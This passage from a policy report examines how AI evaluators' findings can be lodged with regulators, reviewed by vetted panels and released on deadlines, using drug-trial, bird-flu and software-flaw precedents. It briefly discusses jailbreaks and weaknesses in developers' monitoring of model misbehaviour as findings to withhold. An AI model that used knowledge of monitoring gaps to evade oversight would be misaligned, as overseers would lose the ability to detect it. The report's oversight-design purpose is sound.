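| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The articles also overstated the drugs' average advantage over a placebo by about a third, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, so the agency's approvals weren't necessarily wrong, but doctors had good reason to expect more benefit than the drugs provided.

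The table includes both problems that can affect an AI evaluation. The 23 unpublished trials are omissions. The 11 questionable or negative trials that journals presented as positive are closer to softening, although some of the articles also replaced the planned main measurement with a more flattering one. Turner and colleagues couldn't establish who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the missing trials to journals, or editors may have rejected them.

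Researchers could find the missing trials only because companies had to tell the FDA about their trials. If the agency had received only the unedited manuscripts of the 51 published articles, nobody could have used its files to discover the other 23 trials. Similarly, an AI regulator that received evaluators' draft reports without a list of tests could not use them to discover tests that the drafts left out.

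The study also shows that results lodged with a regulator can take many years to correct the public record. The FDA held the negative results from the start and used them in its own decisions. But it didn't check journal articles against its files, and doctors relied on the articles when prescribing for up to two decades before Turner's team made the comparison. The FDA needed the full results to decide whether to allow a drug on sale, but AI regulators mostly have no such decision to make. No British or Californian official has to approve an AI model before its release, so a report lodged with them might go unread without anyone noticing.

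Reporting has since improved. In a 2022 follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues found 15 trials that the FDA didn't consider positive. Journals reported seven accurately, compared with three of 36 in the original study. By then, companies knew that outsiders could check journal articles against the FDA's records, but they also faced a 2007 law on posting results publicly and much more pressure from journals, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to lodging.

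### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA won't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years the agency kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients knew only what the company chose to announce. FDA staff could see both the letters and the announcements, and in 2015 Lurie, Chahal and colleagues published a comparison in the medical journal *BMJ*. They split 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into 687 separate statements about what was wrong, then looked for each statement in the company's press release.

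The press releases contained 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 they issued one that matched none of the FDA's statements. Companies therefore gave the public none of the agency's reasons in about two out of five rejections.

The 14% figure is a little unfair, because a press release is short and many of the FDA's statements concerned minor matters. Omissions of serious findings are more informative. The FDA called for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 19 of the matching press releases mentioned it. In seven letters the FDA reported that more patients had died among those taking the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

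Lurie's team reported these results as totals, without naming companies, because the letters were still confidential. Similarly, an AI regulator that couldn't discuss any single report could still announce each year how many results evaluators had lodged, how many had been published, and how many of the unpublished ones were worse than those published. But there are so few developers that readers might guess which results belonged to which. To prevent this, a regulator might have to combine several years of reports, which would make the figures less useful.

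In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had later approved, citing the 2015 study by its own staff as a reason. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs still awaiting approval or withdrawn by their makers, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets before publishing the letters. Anyone can now repeat Lurie's comparison for a named company.

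Lodging would probably reveal less in AI evaluation than both studies suggest. Drug companies ran or paid for most of the trials in Turner's study and wrote all the press releases in Lurie's, and they stood to gain from each drug's sales. METR doesn't sell the models it tests or take the developers' money, so its drafts and public reports may differ less. Disagreements were also easy to see in the FDA's trials because the company had fixed a measure of success in advance. Many AI evaluations have no such measure, so an official could read both versions of a report and still be unsure which was fairer.

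### Leaks

An archive of unredacted evaluations would attract attackers because it could contain working attack methods, details of several rival companies' research, and a comparison of which models are most dangerous. Attackers have already broken into similar collections. In late 2020, attackers stole files on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that companies had submitted to the European Medicines Agency for review. Some of the files later appeared online, and the agency found that the attackers had altered some of these in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. In January 2024, attackers broke into a US government system that held security assessments of chemical plants. The agency in charge had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the attackers had taken any.

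As the simplest protection, the evaluator could lodge only scores and conclusions with the regulator, and keep the dangerous details at a government laboratory that already handles such material. An official checking for omissions needs to know that a model passed test 7 and what the test measured, but not the prompts or the model's answers. Publishing a hash of each file would also expose the kind of tampering that followed the vaccine theft.

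For a passive archive, the evaluator can encrypt the report and divide the key so that no single office can open it. Let the key be a number, s. The evaluator picks another random number, a, and draws the line y = s + ax. It gives the regulator the line's height at x = 1, gives a court the height at x = 2, and keeps the height at x = 3. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off s where x = 0. A single point is consistent with every possible s, so a thief who robs one office learns nothing about the key. In practice, a computer uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which makes this exactly true. An official who needs a court's agreement to read each report won't compare many of them, so this arrangement suits an archive for investigations better than a regulator that checks every report.

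Developers may fear freedom-of-information requests as much as hackers, since making a request takes no technical skill. American law offers considerable protection. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the government can withhold commercial information that its owner keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. SB 53 goes further and exempts the summaries that developers send to California from the state's public records law. EU law protects companies less. In 2020 the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical report that PTC Therapeutics had submitted, and rejected the company's argument that such reports were confidential by default.

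A complete exemption would protect secrets, but it would also keep outsiders from using the files to expose misleading reports. Turner's team obtained some of the older FDA reviews only because other researchers had requested them under freedom-of-information law. If a law had sealed those files forever, the agency would still have known about the 36 questionable and negative trials, but nobody outside it could have shown that the journals were misleading. Exempting dangerous methods permanently and other material only for some years would protect most of what developers reasonably want to hide.

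### Regulators that can't judge, or don't look

Officials may not understand the reports they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with earthquakes, floods and wildfires, and can't easily hire people who could work at METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with a proposed US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would constrain developers only if CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

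Comparing two versions of a report takes much less capacity than testing a model. Software can mark every difference, and METR's own list has only 15 evaluation reports in three and a half years. A few officials could read everything the main evaluators produce and call in an expert when a change looked important. Drafting the duty could be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents has no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years later. A duty to lodge reports on "serious risks" could have the same problem. A duty to lodge every report that an evaluator sends to a developer for review would be much easier to define.

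A regulator with enough skill to assess the unredacted reports may still not read them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on a US government website within a year of completion. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and by the date of the study for 64%, and the government had not fined anyone. Anyone could detect this failure by counting the results on the website, but outsiders could not see whether an AI regulator was neglecting a confidential archive. Receipt numbers in published reports would help, because readers could use them to list the reports for which the regulator had missed its deadline to publish a finding.

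Governments can also have their own reasons not to look. They may want their country's AI companies to succeed, or use the same models in their armed forces. The US administration's refusal to release its testing framework gives outsiders little basis for trust. Lodging a second copy abroad would make it harder for one government to bury a finding, and Byrne's committee would clearly have benefited from this. But every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and the US government might not allow a report on a model's weapons abilities to leave the country. A foreign copy limited to the list of tests, the scores and the conclusions would carry less risk of a leak.

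### Writing for the file

An evaluator that knows an official will read its report might hedge conclusions it would have put bluntly to the developer, or report its worst findings by telephone instead of in writing. The developer would then lose frank advice, and the regulator would receive a bland document. In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one, and a company might well prefer a shorter private report if the government received a copy.

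A randomised trial of a similar change gives some reassurance. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers that their signed comments might appear online. The quality of the reviews hardly changed, but reviewers spent longer on them, and many of those invited refused to take part. Evaluators might be less affected, because a report lodged confidentially would not be published. The refusals are more worrying for AI, because developers can refuse too. If lodging applied only to companies that invite evaluators in, a company could avoid it by inviting nobody. The EU's requirement that developers justify the absence of outside evaluators makes this slightly harder, and a law requiring an outside evaluation would prevent it.

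A permanent record could also make evaluators blunter. If a model caused a disaster, investigators would read the lodged draft, and an evaluator that had seen warning signs would want the draft to show that it had reported them. Evaluators that care about their reputation would then have a reason not to soften their findings before the developer sees them. But some evaluators will probably worry more about a developer that controls their access next month than about a possible investigation in five years, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on the draft's wording alone. Test scores that software records and lodges automatically give evaluators less room to soften the results, and an official can compare the scores with the draft to see whether the evaluator's conclusion was milder than its results.

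## Review of withheld dangerous findings by vetted experts

An official who compares two versions of a report can see that a finding is missing, but may not know enough virology or mathematics to judge whether it is real, or too dangerous to publish. A vetted panel could make that judgment. It would be a small group of experts with security clearance who read the full finding in private and then publish a short verdict on three questions:

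1. Is the finding real?
2. Is the public summary of it fair?
3. Were the redactions necessary?

### What the panel reads and publishes

To answer these questions, the panel needs the evaluator's draft from before the developer's review, the published version, and the reason for each redaction. It also needs the full list of tests and results, as an official comparing drafts would. It should be able to question both the evaluator and the developer, because a written finding can mislead even careful experts.

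The panel could choose its answers from a list fixed in advance, such as "yes", "partly" and "no". Three questions with three possible answers each allow only 27 verdicts, so the panel can't give away much by careless wording. But if the public report doesn't mention that a model can help grow a virus, attackers would learn this from a "yes" to the first question. In that case the panel should answer only the other two.

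If the developer appointed the panel, it could pick friendly reviewers, and if the evaluator did, it would be choosing the judges of its own work. A public authority could instead keep a list of cleared experts, let the developer and the evaluator each strike out a few names, and draw the panel by lot from the rest. Choosing which redactions to review matters as much, because a developer that makes this choice will send the ones it can defend. Under a simple rule, the panel would review every redaction whose stated reason is danger to the public and that the evaluator considers important to its conclusions.

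### Two papers on bird flu

The best-documented attempt at this kind of review concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people but had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections by February 2013. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin both submitted papers to leading journals.

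The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an outside panel that the NIH manages, whether the papers were safe to publish. On October 12, couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined in, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers. On November 21, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive.

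The government accepted this advice but couldn't carry it out. American export controls exempt basic research only if the researchers share it freely, so when the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss the details with colleagues abroad. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that these rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the World Health Organization was also concerned that some countries might stop supplying flu samples if only selected people received the results. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supply samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research.

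The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. By then its members understood that they could recommend only full publication or none. One member, Michael Imperiale, recalled in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) being told that "it wouldn't be possible to have a sharing system for only some people". The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Collins and the health secretary agreed in April, and both papers came out that year.

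Legal obstacles were only one reason for the change. Fouchier's airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses directly into their windpipes, as the editor of *Science* explained in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). Not everyone had understood this from the first manuscripts. Fouchier had also presented his results in ominous terms at a conference, and the early debate assumed that the airborne virus was deadly to ferrets. A panel can therefore correct a summary that is too alarming as well as one that is too mild, but it may have to question the researchers first.

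Even after questioning Fouchier, the board members disagreed about what his data meant. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. A verdict of "safe to publish" alone would have hidden the disagreement. By publishing the vote and both sets of reasons, the board showed outsiders how uncertain the judgment was without revealing how to make the virus.

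The government managed to let a fixed group read the papers and give an opinion, although it failed to distribute the methods to a large and changing group of scientists around the world. For the March meeting, it obtained American and Dutch export licences so that foreign experts could read paper copies, which they had to return. The case therefore doesn't show that vetted access can't work, although it is often cited as proof of this. A panel that checks an AI evaluator's redactions needs only this kind of reading access, but a worldwide distribution system would matter if laboratories or vaccine makers had to act on the finding.

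A panel for AI would still have to settle the legal questions before it could read any findings. American rules can treat telling a foreigner something inside the United States as an export, so a biological finding might need a licence before a British reviewer could see it. Speed is another problem, because the board took 40 days over its first reading and the voluntary US framework gives the government at most 30 days with a new AI model before release. Both the majority and the minority on the board asked the government to build a secure way of sharing sensitive findings. That spring, the NIH thought nobody could do this quickly, if at all, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

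### Secret weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026 a British official publicly assessed a finding by AI companies, much as a review panel would. On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

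On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

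Whitehouse's confirmation was valuable because AI companies gain from impressive claims about their models, and a sceptic could otherwise have dismissed this one as advertising. The public can also watch what the companies do. Both promised to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders can check part of this, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it uses.

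The public also didn't know which algorithms were affected, whether the two companies had found the same weakness, or how much of the work the models had done. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check this without the dates. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be true if the danger is serious but some years off. Bitcoin relies on one of the kinds of mathematics that might be affected, and its owners had to guess whether it was at risk. Its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the joint statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

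Whitehouse answered the first of a panel's three questions and part of the second. He referred questions about why the details were secret to the NSA. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and his published remarks do not make clear whether British mathematicians had worked through the proof themselves. Neither agency is a disinterested judge of secrecy. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and the British centre is part of GCHQ, which does the same for Britain. Both may have reasons unrelated to protecting the public for keeping a working attack secret.

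An academic cryptographer with clearance could have added an opinion on whether the names of the algorithms needed to be hidden too. Defenders would like to know what to replace first, but publishing the names would also show attackers where to look. A zero-knowledge proof might have replaced an expert's word that the attack works, but not an opinion on whether to hide it. The joint statement also contained no hash, so readers can't use it to confirm that any findings published later are the ones the companies had in December 2026.

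### Who already reads withheld findings

Several organisations already see evidence that the public can't. METR read the unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Сизов reports that Anthropic compares the six METR researchers who now work inside the company to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR for this work, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

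Anthropic lists SecureBio among its evaluators for biological risks. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI run their own tests, so they can produce dangerous findings as well as read them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 for knowledge of nuclear weapons, much of which is classified. These bodies have the expertise a review panel would need. However, their access agreements are mostly private, and access alone doesn't oblige them to tell the public whether a developer's redactions were fair.

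The STREAM reporting standard comes closer to requiring a verdict, because it calls for a statement from the independent party that receives any omitted details. Readers would learn little from a statement that only confirms receipt, so the standard would be more useful if it also required that party to say whether the published account was fair.

METR has detailed rules for handling secrets of this kind. It sorts information into six levels, from information that is public to information restricted to a single project team. Staff mark channels and documents with the level, and new employees practise by having a colleague try to get them to reveal something. The rules also cover less obvious slips, such as calendar entries that appear on a meeting-room display, or confirming that METR does not have access to a model. Panel members would likewise need to give a Glomar response, neither confirming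 nor denying, when asked which cases they had reviewed.

These levels control who inside METR knows what. In June 2025, METR proposed different degrees of disclosure for developers, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR had already accepted in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that developers need not share everything, because transparency sometimes reduces security.

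METR also acknowledged that its June proposal could expose commercial secrets to competitors and discourage developers from looking for risks that they would then have to disclose. A panel or a reporting template could discourage developers in the same way. The proposal can expose an omission only if the trusted intermediary who reads the findings has both the right and the duty to publish some conclusion, because outsiders learn nothing if the intermediary stays silent.

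### The chance of a leak

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of n readers leaks with probability p, and one reader's leaking has no connection with another's, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 reviewers independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often such reviewers leak.

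More readers also make it likelier that somebody notices a misleading summary. Suppose each has a 70% chance of noticing, again independently:

| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices a misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 46 | 37% | Over 99.9% |

The first few readers provide almost all of the benefit, but the risk keeps growing as more are added. On these numbers, a panel should have three to five members. The last row roughly matches the number of board members and advisers involved in the first H5N1 review, far more than it needed for a sound opinion.

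Both columns assume that reviewers miss things independently of one another, which is doubtful. Five virologists who trained in the same few laboratories may all miss the same thing, so a panel would do better with a mixture of skills, such as one virologist, one person who tests AI models and one statistician.

If each of 20 readers has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is between 1% and 20%, however their leaks are connected. It would be 1% if they could only leak all together, for instance through a theft from the one server that holds all their copies. The formula for independent leaks gives 18%, which is near the top of that range, so dropping the assumption of independence could raise the chance only slightly but could lower it a lot.

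The greater danger is that the 1%, which is based on how discreet each person is, leaves out risks that the readers share, such as someone breaking into the panel's email system. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the total for 20 readers rises to 22%. Cutting the panel to five brings the total down to about 10%, but no cut can bring it below 5%, so a reading room with paper copies would then help more than a smaller panel. A larger panel can also make each reader more likely to leak, because a reader who knows that 19 others have the same file may expect that nobody could trace a leak. If this doubles each person's probability to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaks is 33%, even without the email risk.

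A panel adds less risk when more people already know the secret. If 100 of a developer's employees know it, the same formula gives a 63% chance of a leak without a panel, and five reviewers raise it only to 65%, so the developer can't plausibly refuse a panel for fear of leaks. If only three people know, five reviewers raise the chance from 3% to 8%, and the fear of leaks deserves more weight.

Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. There is no report of any H5N1 reviewer leaking the methods, but a letter from one of them, Michael Osterholm, reached the press two weeks after the March meeting. In it he mainly complained about how officials had run the review, but he also revealed that Fouchier had found a further mutation, not described in his paper, that let the virus spread between ferrets with less laboratory work. Other laboratories could learn from the letter that such a mutation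 existed, though not how to produce it. METR keeps a log of its own slips and near misses. If a review panel kept a similar log and published the yearly count, outsiders could estimate p with less guesswork.

### Reviewers and their ties

Few people understand both dangerous biology and the testing of AI models, and fewer still have a security clearance. Many of them have worked for an AI developer, hope to work for one, or have friends at one. Anthropic requires evaluators not to hold equity in the company they evaluate, which addresses the conflict that is easiest to detect. Social ties are harder to rule out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would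 often have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and friendship with an engineer doesn't make a reviewer dishonest. But ties that would be tolerable in an ordinary evaluator are more serious in a panel that publishes only its verdict, because readers have only the reviewers' word. If the evidence were also published, readers could judge it with the ties in mind.

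The H5N1 board had the same difficulty. The NIH had paid for the research, managed the board and funded many of its members' own work. Imperiale admitted he had considered that he might offend his funder, but said he followed his conscience. Osterholm complained in his letter that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and would be affected by the board's decision, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). The NIH replied that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality.

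A panel can consult experts who have conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. People who work with a developer could explain the finding and answer questions, then leave before the vote. The voting members could come from neighbouring fields, such as retired weapons scientists or academic virologists who have never worked with an AI company. They would need longer to understand the tests, but they would have less to lose by criticising a developer. Paying them from a common fund for a fixed term, rather than case by case, would keep them from depending on being invited to the next review.

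### When the verdict is too short

A panel's short answers protect secret findings, but they can also hide that a public report understates those findings. Suppose a model found the fault in a failed virus culture in nine attempts out of ten, and the public report describes this as "some help with one laboratory step". A panel asked whether the summary is fair might answer "yes" because nothing in it is false, or "partly" because it makes the result sound minor. Readers who saw "partly" wouldn't know whether the panel objected to a trivial phrase or to the whole conclusion.

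The panel could grade the danger of the withheld findings before it reads the published summary. It might use a five-point scale, from "no more help than a textbook" to "could replace an expert", and the evaluator would grade its own published conclusion on the same scale. If the evaluator gives its conclusion a 2 and the panel gives the findings a 4, readers can see how far the summary understates the danger. Attackers would learn that the model is more dangerous than the report implied, but not which step it helped with or how to get the answer.

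The grades should appear with the number of members who chose each one, because an average of 3 could mean that every member saw a moderate danger, or that half saw almost none and half saw a potential disaster. The panel also needs a contractual right to publish an unfavourable grade on a fixed date without the developer's approval. Otherwise, the developer could use the panel as an endorsement by releasing good grades and delaying bad ones, which would leave readers worse informed than if there were no panel.

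## Deadlines that end withholding

A redaction that a vetted panel considers necessary today may protect nobody in two years. Without a time limit, the passage stays secret until someone persuades the developer to release it. A deadline requires the evaluator to publish the passage on a set date unless someone justifies keeping it secret. Whoever wants it kept secret must make the case again when an extension runs out.

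The people who set a deadline have to decide five things:

- when the clock starts
- how long it runs
- who can grant an extension
- what the evaluator announces at once
- what it never releases

### Google's rule for software flaws

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. When it finds one, it privately tells the company or project responsible for the software, which then has 90 days to fix the flaw. If they miss the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details.

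Before this, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. Vendors have mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it began allowing 14 extra days for a fix that was nearly ready. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within the extra 14. Project Zero published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. There is no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, but one of them responded 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product.

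Project Zero has changed the rule several times. In 2020 it published details on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw much earlier. Vendors worried that attackers would get the details before most users had installed the fix, so Willis (2021) announced a "90+30" rule. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero would wait 30 days and publish on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero would still publish on day 90. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

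In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) then announced a return to a single date. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. It plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich's main reason is that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and lets them work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The 30 days after a fix therefore no longer gave users much protection.

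She also had a practical reason. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate with every vendor over whether a flaw counts as fixed. The new rule depends only on the date of the report, so software can apply it, and outsiders can check it more easily than they can check the dates in Anthropic's ledger of sealed flaws.

As exceptions to its usual deadline, Project Zero publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and it can delay publication to prevent harm on a very large scale. It has granted such delays five times in 12 years and lists them publicly, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in computer processors, whose details came out 216 days after they were reported.

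### Announcing a secret within a week

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each flaw, on a trial basis, about a week after reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) mainly wanted to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, such as phone makers that use another firm's chips. He called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because everyone already knows that complex software has flaws.

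The announcements also let outsiders see how much Project Zero is withholding. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them in Apple products. Readers could learn almost nothing about how to attack those products, but they knew how many reports to expect and that the first were due on November 23, so they could notice if one failed to appear.

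A separate table listed six flaws that were past their deadlines and still unfixed. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about two of them for 231 days. This is some evidence that Project Zero doesn't use the list to protect its employer. Still, outsiders have to trust that Project Zero lists every flaw it reports.

An evaluator could publish a similar notice: "Finding 3 of 4. Risk domain: cyberattack. Sent to the developer on March 1. Full text due on May 30." If the notice included a hash of the full text, readers could later confirm that the released text was the original. A redaction log also shows that something is missing, but the notice adds a deadline, so readers can tell if the evaluator breaks its promise to publish.

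Unlike evaluators, Project Zero doesn't need a vendor's permission to publish. An evaluator would need a contract that guarantees its right to publish the notice and, at the deadline, the finding.

### A deadline that many trial sponsors miss

American law gives the sponsors of many clinical trials a year to post their results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, but by September 2019 they had met that deadline for only 41% of the trials due. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that the median trial took 424 days to report, about two months late. The deadline had some effect, since sponsors posted many more results as it approached. Companies were more likely to meet it than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. US government trials had the worst record, with 31% on time.

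The FDA could fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but an official had told them that it preferred voluntary compliance.

Enforcement has remained light. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the website. The share in 2019 was 36%, but the two analyses selected trials differently. According to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page shows no fine for any of the eight. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters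 in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the FDA has agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition to start imposing fines.

Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold accept that this may happen in a few cases, but in their experience most sponsors that miss the deadline do so because staff leave or nobody is clearly responsible. Either way, the results stay hidden if the sponsor does nothing.

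Under Project Zero's rule, by contrast, the details come out if a vendor does nothing, because Project Zero already has the text. An AI deadline should therefore leave publication to someone other than the developer. The evaluator could publish, or a regulator with a lodged copy could do so if the evaluator failed to. Fines would then matter less, because the developer couldn't delay publication simply by missing a date.

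Outsiders can also help enforce deadlines if the due dates are public. The Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* names the sponsor of each overdue trial, because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. Readers could use evaluators' notices to keep a similar list of overdue AI findings.

### Which findings become safer

A release date makes sense only if, by then, the finding will be less dangerous or the public's need to know will outweigh the remaining danger. Whether these conditions hold can vary greatly, as four kinds of finding show.

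Developers can patch some jailbreaks (prompts or tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a patch reaches every user at once, and the danger can fall sharply in a day. But the same trick may work on other companies' models, so the evaluator needs to warn those companies too.

Suppose an evaluator learns which kinds of misbehaviour a developer's monitoring fails to catch in a model that will soon be replaced. This information is useful to an attacker while the model is in service, but much less useful once the developer withdraws the model. The new model may have the same weaknesses, so the evaluator should repeat the tests on it before publishing.

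Working instructions for growing a dangerous virus remain dangerous after the developer fixes or withdraws the model that wrote them. They may become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper. A new vaccine could reduce the danger, but nobody can predict when that will happen. The evaluator should therefore set a date for reviewing whether to keep the instructions secret, but not a date for releasing them.

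A secret training method loses value as rivals discover it for themselves. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the method in any month. After six months, the chance that at least one has found it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But the chance that a particular rival still hasn't found it is 0.9^6, or 53%, so publication would still help about half of them. This falls to 28% after a year and 8% after two. Publishing the method can therefore still do harm after one rival has it, particularly if the others have weaker safeguards.

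An evaluator may not know which kind of finding it has. For example, a jailbreak that looks easy to patch may turn out to work on every model. The evaluator should therefore assign each finding to a category before the withholding period starts, and let an outside expert change the category if new evidence justifies it.

### One timetable for four findings

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a model that runs only on the developer's servers, and sends the developer one finding of each kind on March 1, 2027. The deadlines run from that date. If they ran from the date the public report came out, the developer could delay every release by taking longer to review the report.

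| Finding | Announced by March 8 | Released later | Longest extension | Never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | That it exists, and its deadline | May 30, 2027: how it works in outline, how often it succeeded, and whether the developer has fixed it | 30 days | Prompts that still work on any major model |
| Weaknesses of a model that the developer plans to withdraw on August 1 | Number of tests and risk domain | On withdrawal, or on August 28, 2027 at the latest: full results | None | Customer data |
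| Biological protocol | That the evaluator is withholding biological results | May 30, 2027: the conclusion and a vetted panel's verdict | 30 days | The protocol, with a review every two years |
| Training insight | That the finding concerns the speed of AI research | March 1, 2028, or when someone else publishes the method: full finding | Six months | Nothing |

The second finding needs a fixed deadline because the developer decides when to withdraw the model. Without one, the developer could keep the results secret by keeping the old model in service for a few customers. America's audit regulator uses a different condition, publishing certain criticisms of an audit firm only if the firm fails to fix the problems within twelve months. Applying this rule to AI findings would encourage developers to fix problems, but the public would never learn about the ones fixed in time.

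### Dates in AI proposals

Most deadlines in current AI rules apply to what developers send to officials, such as the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for redactions to be temporary, but readers can't hold anyone to this unless each redaction has an end date.

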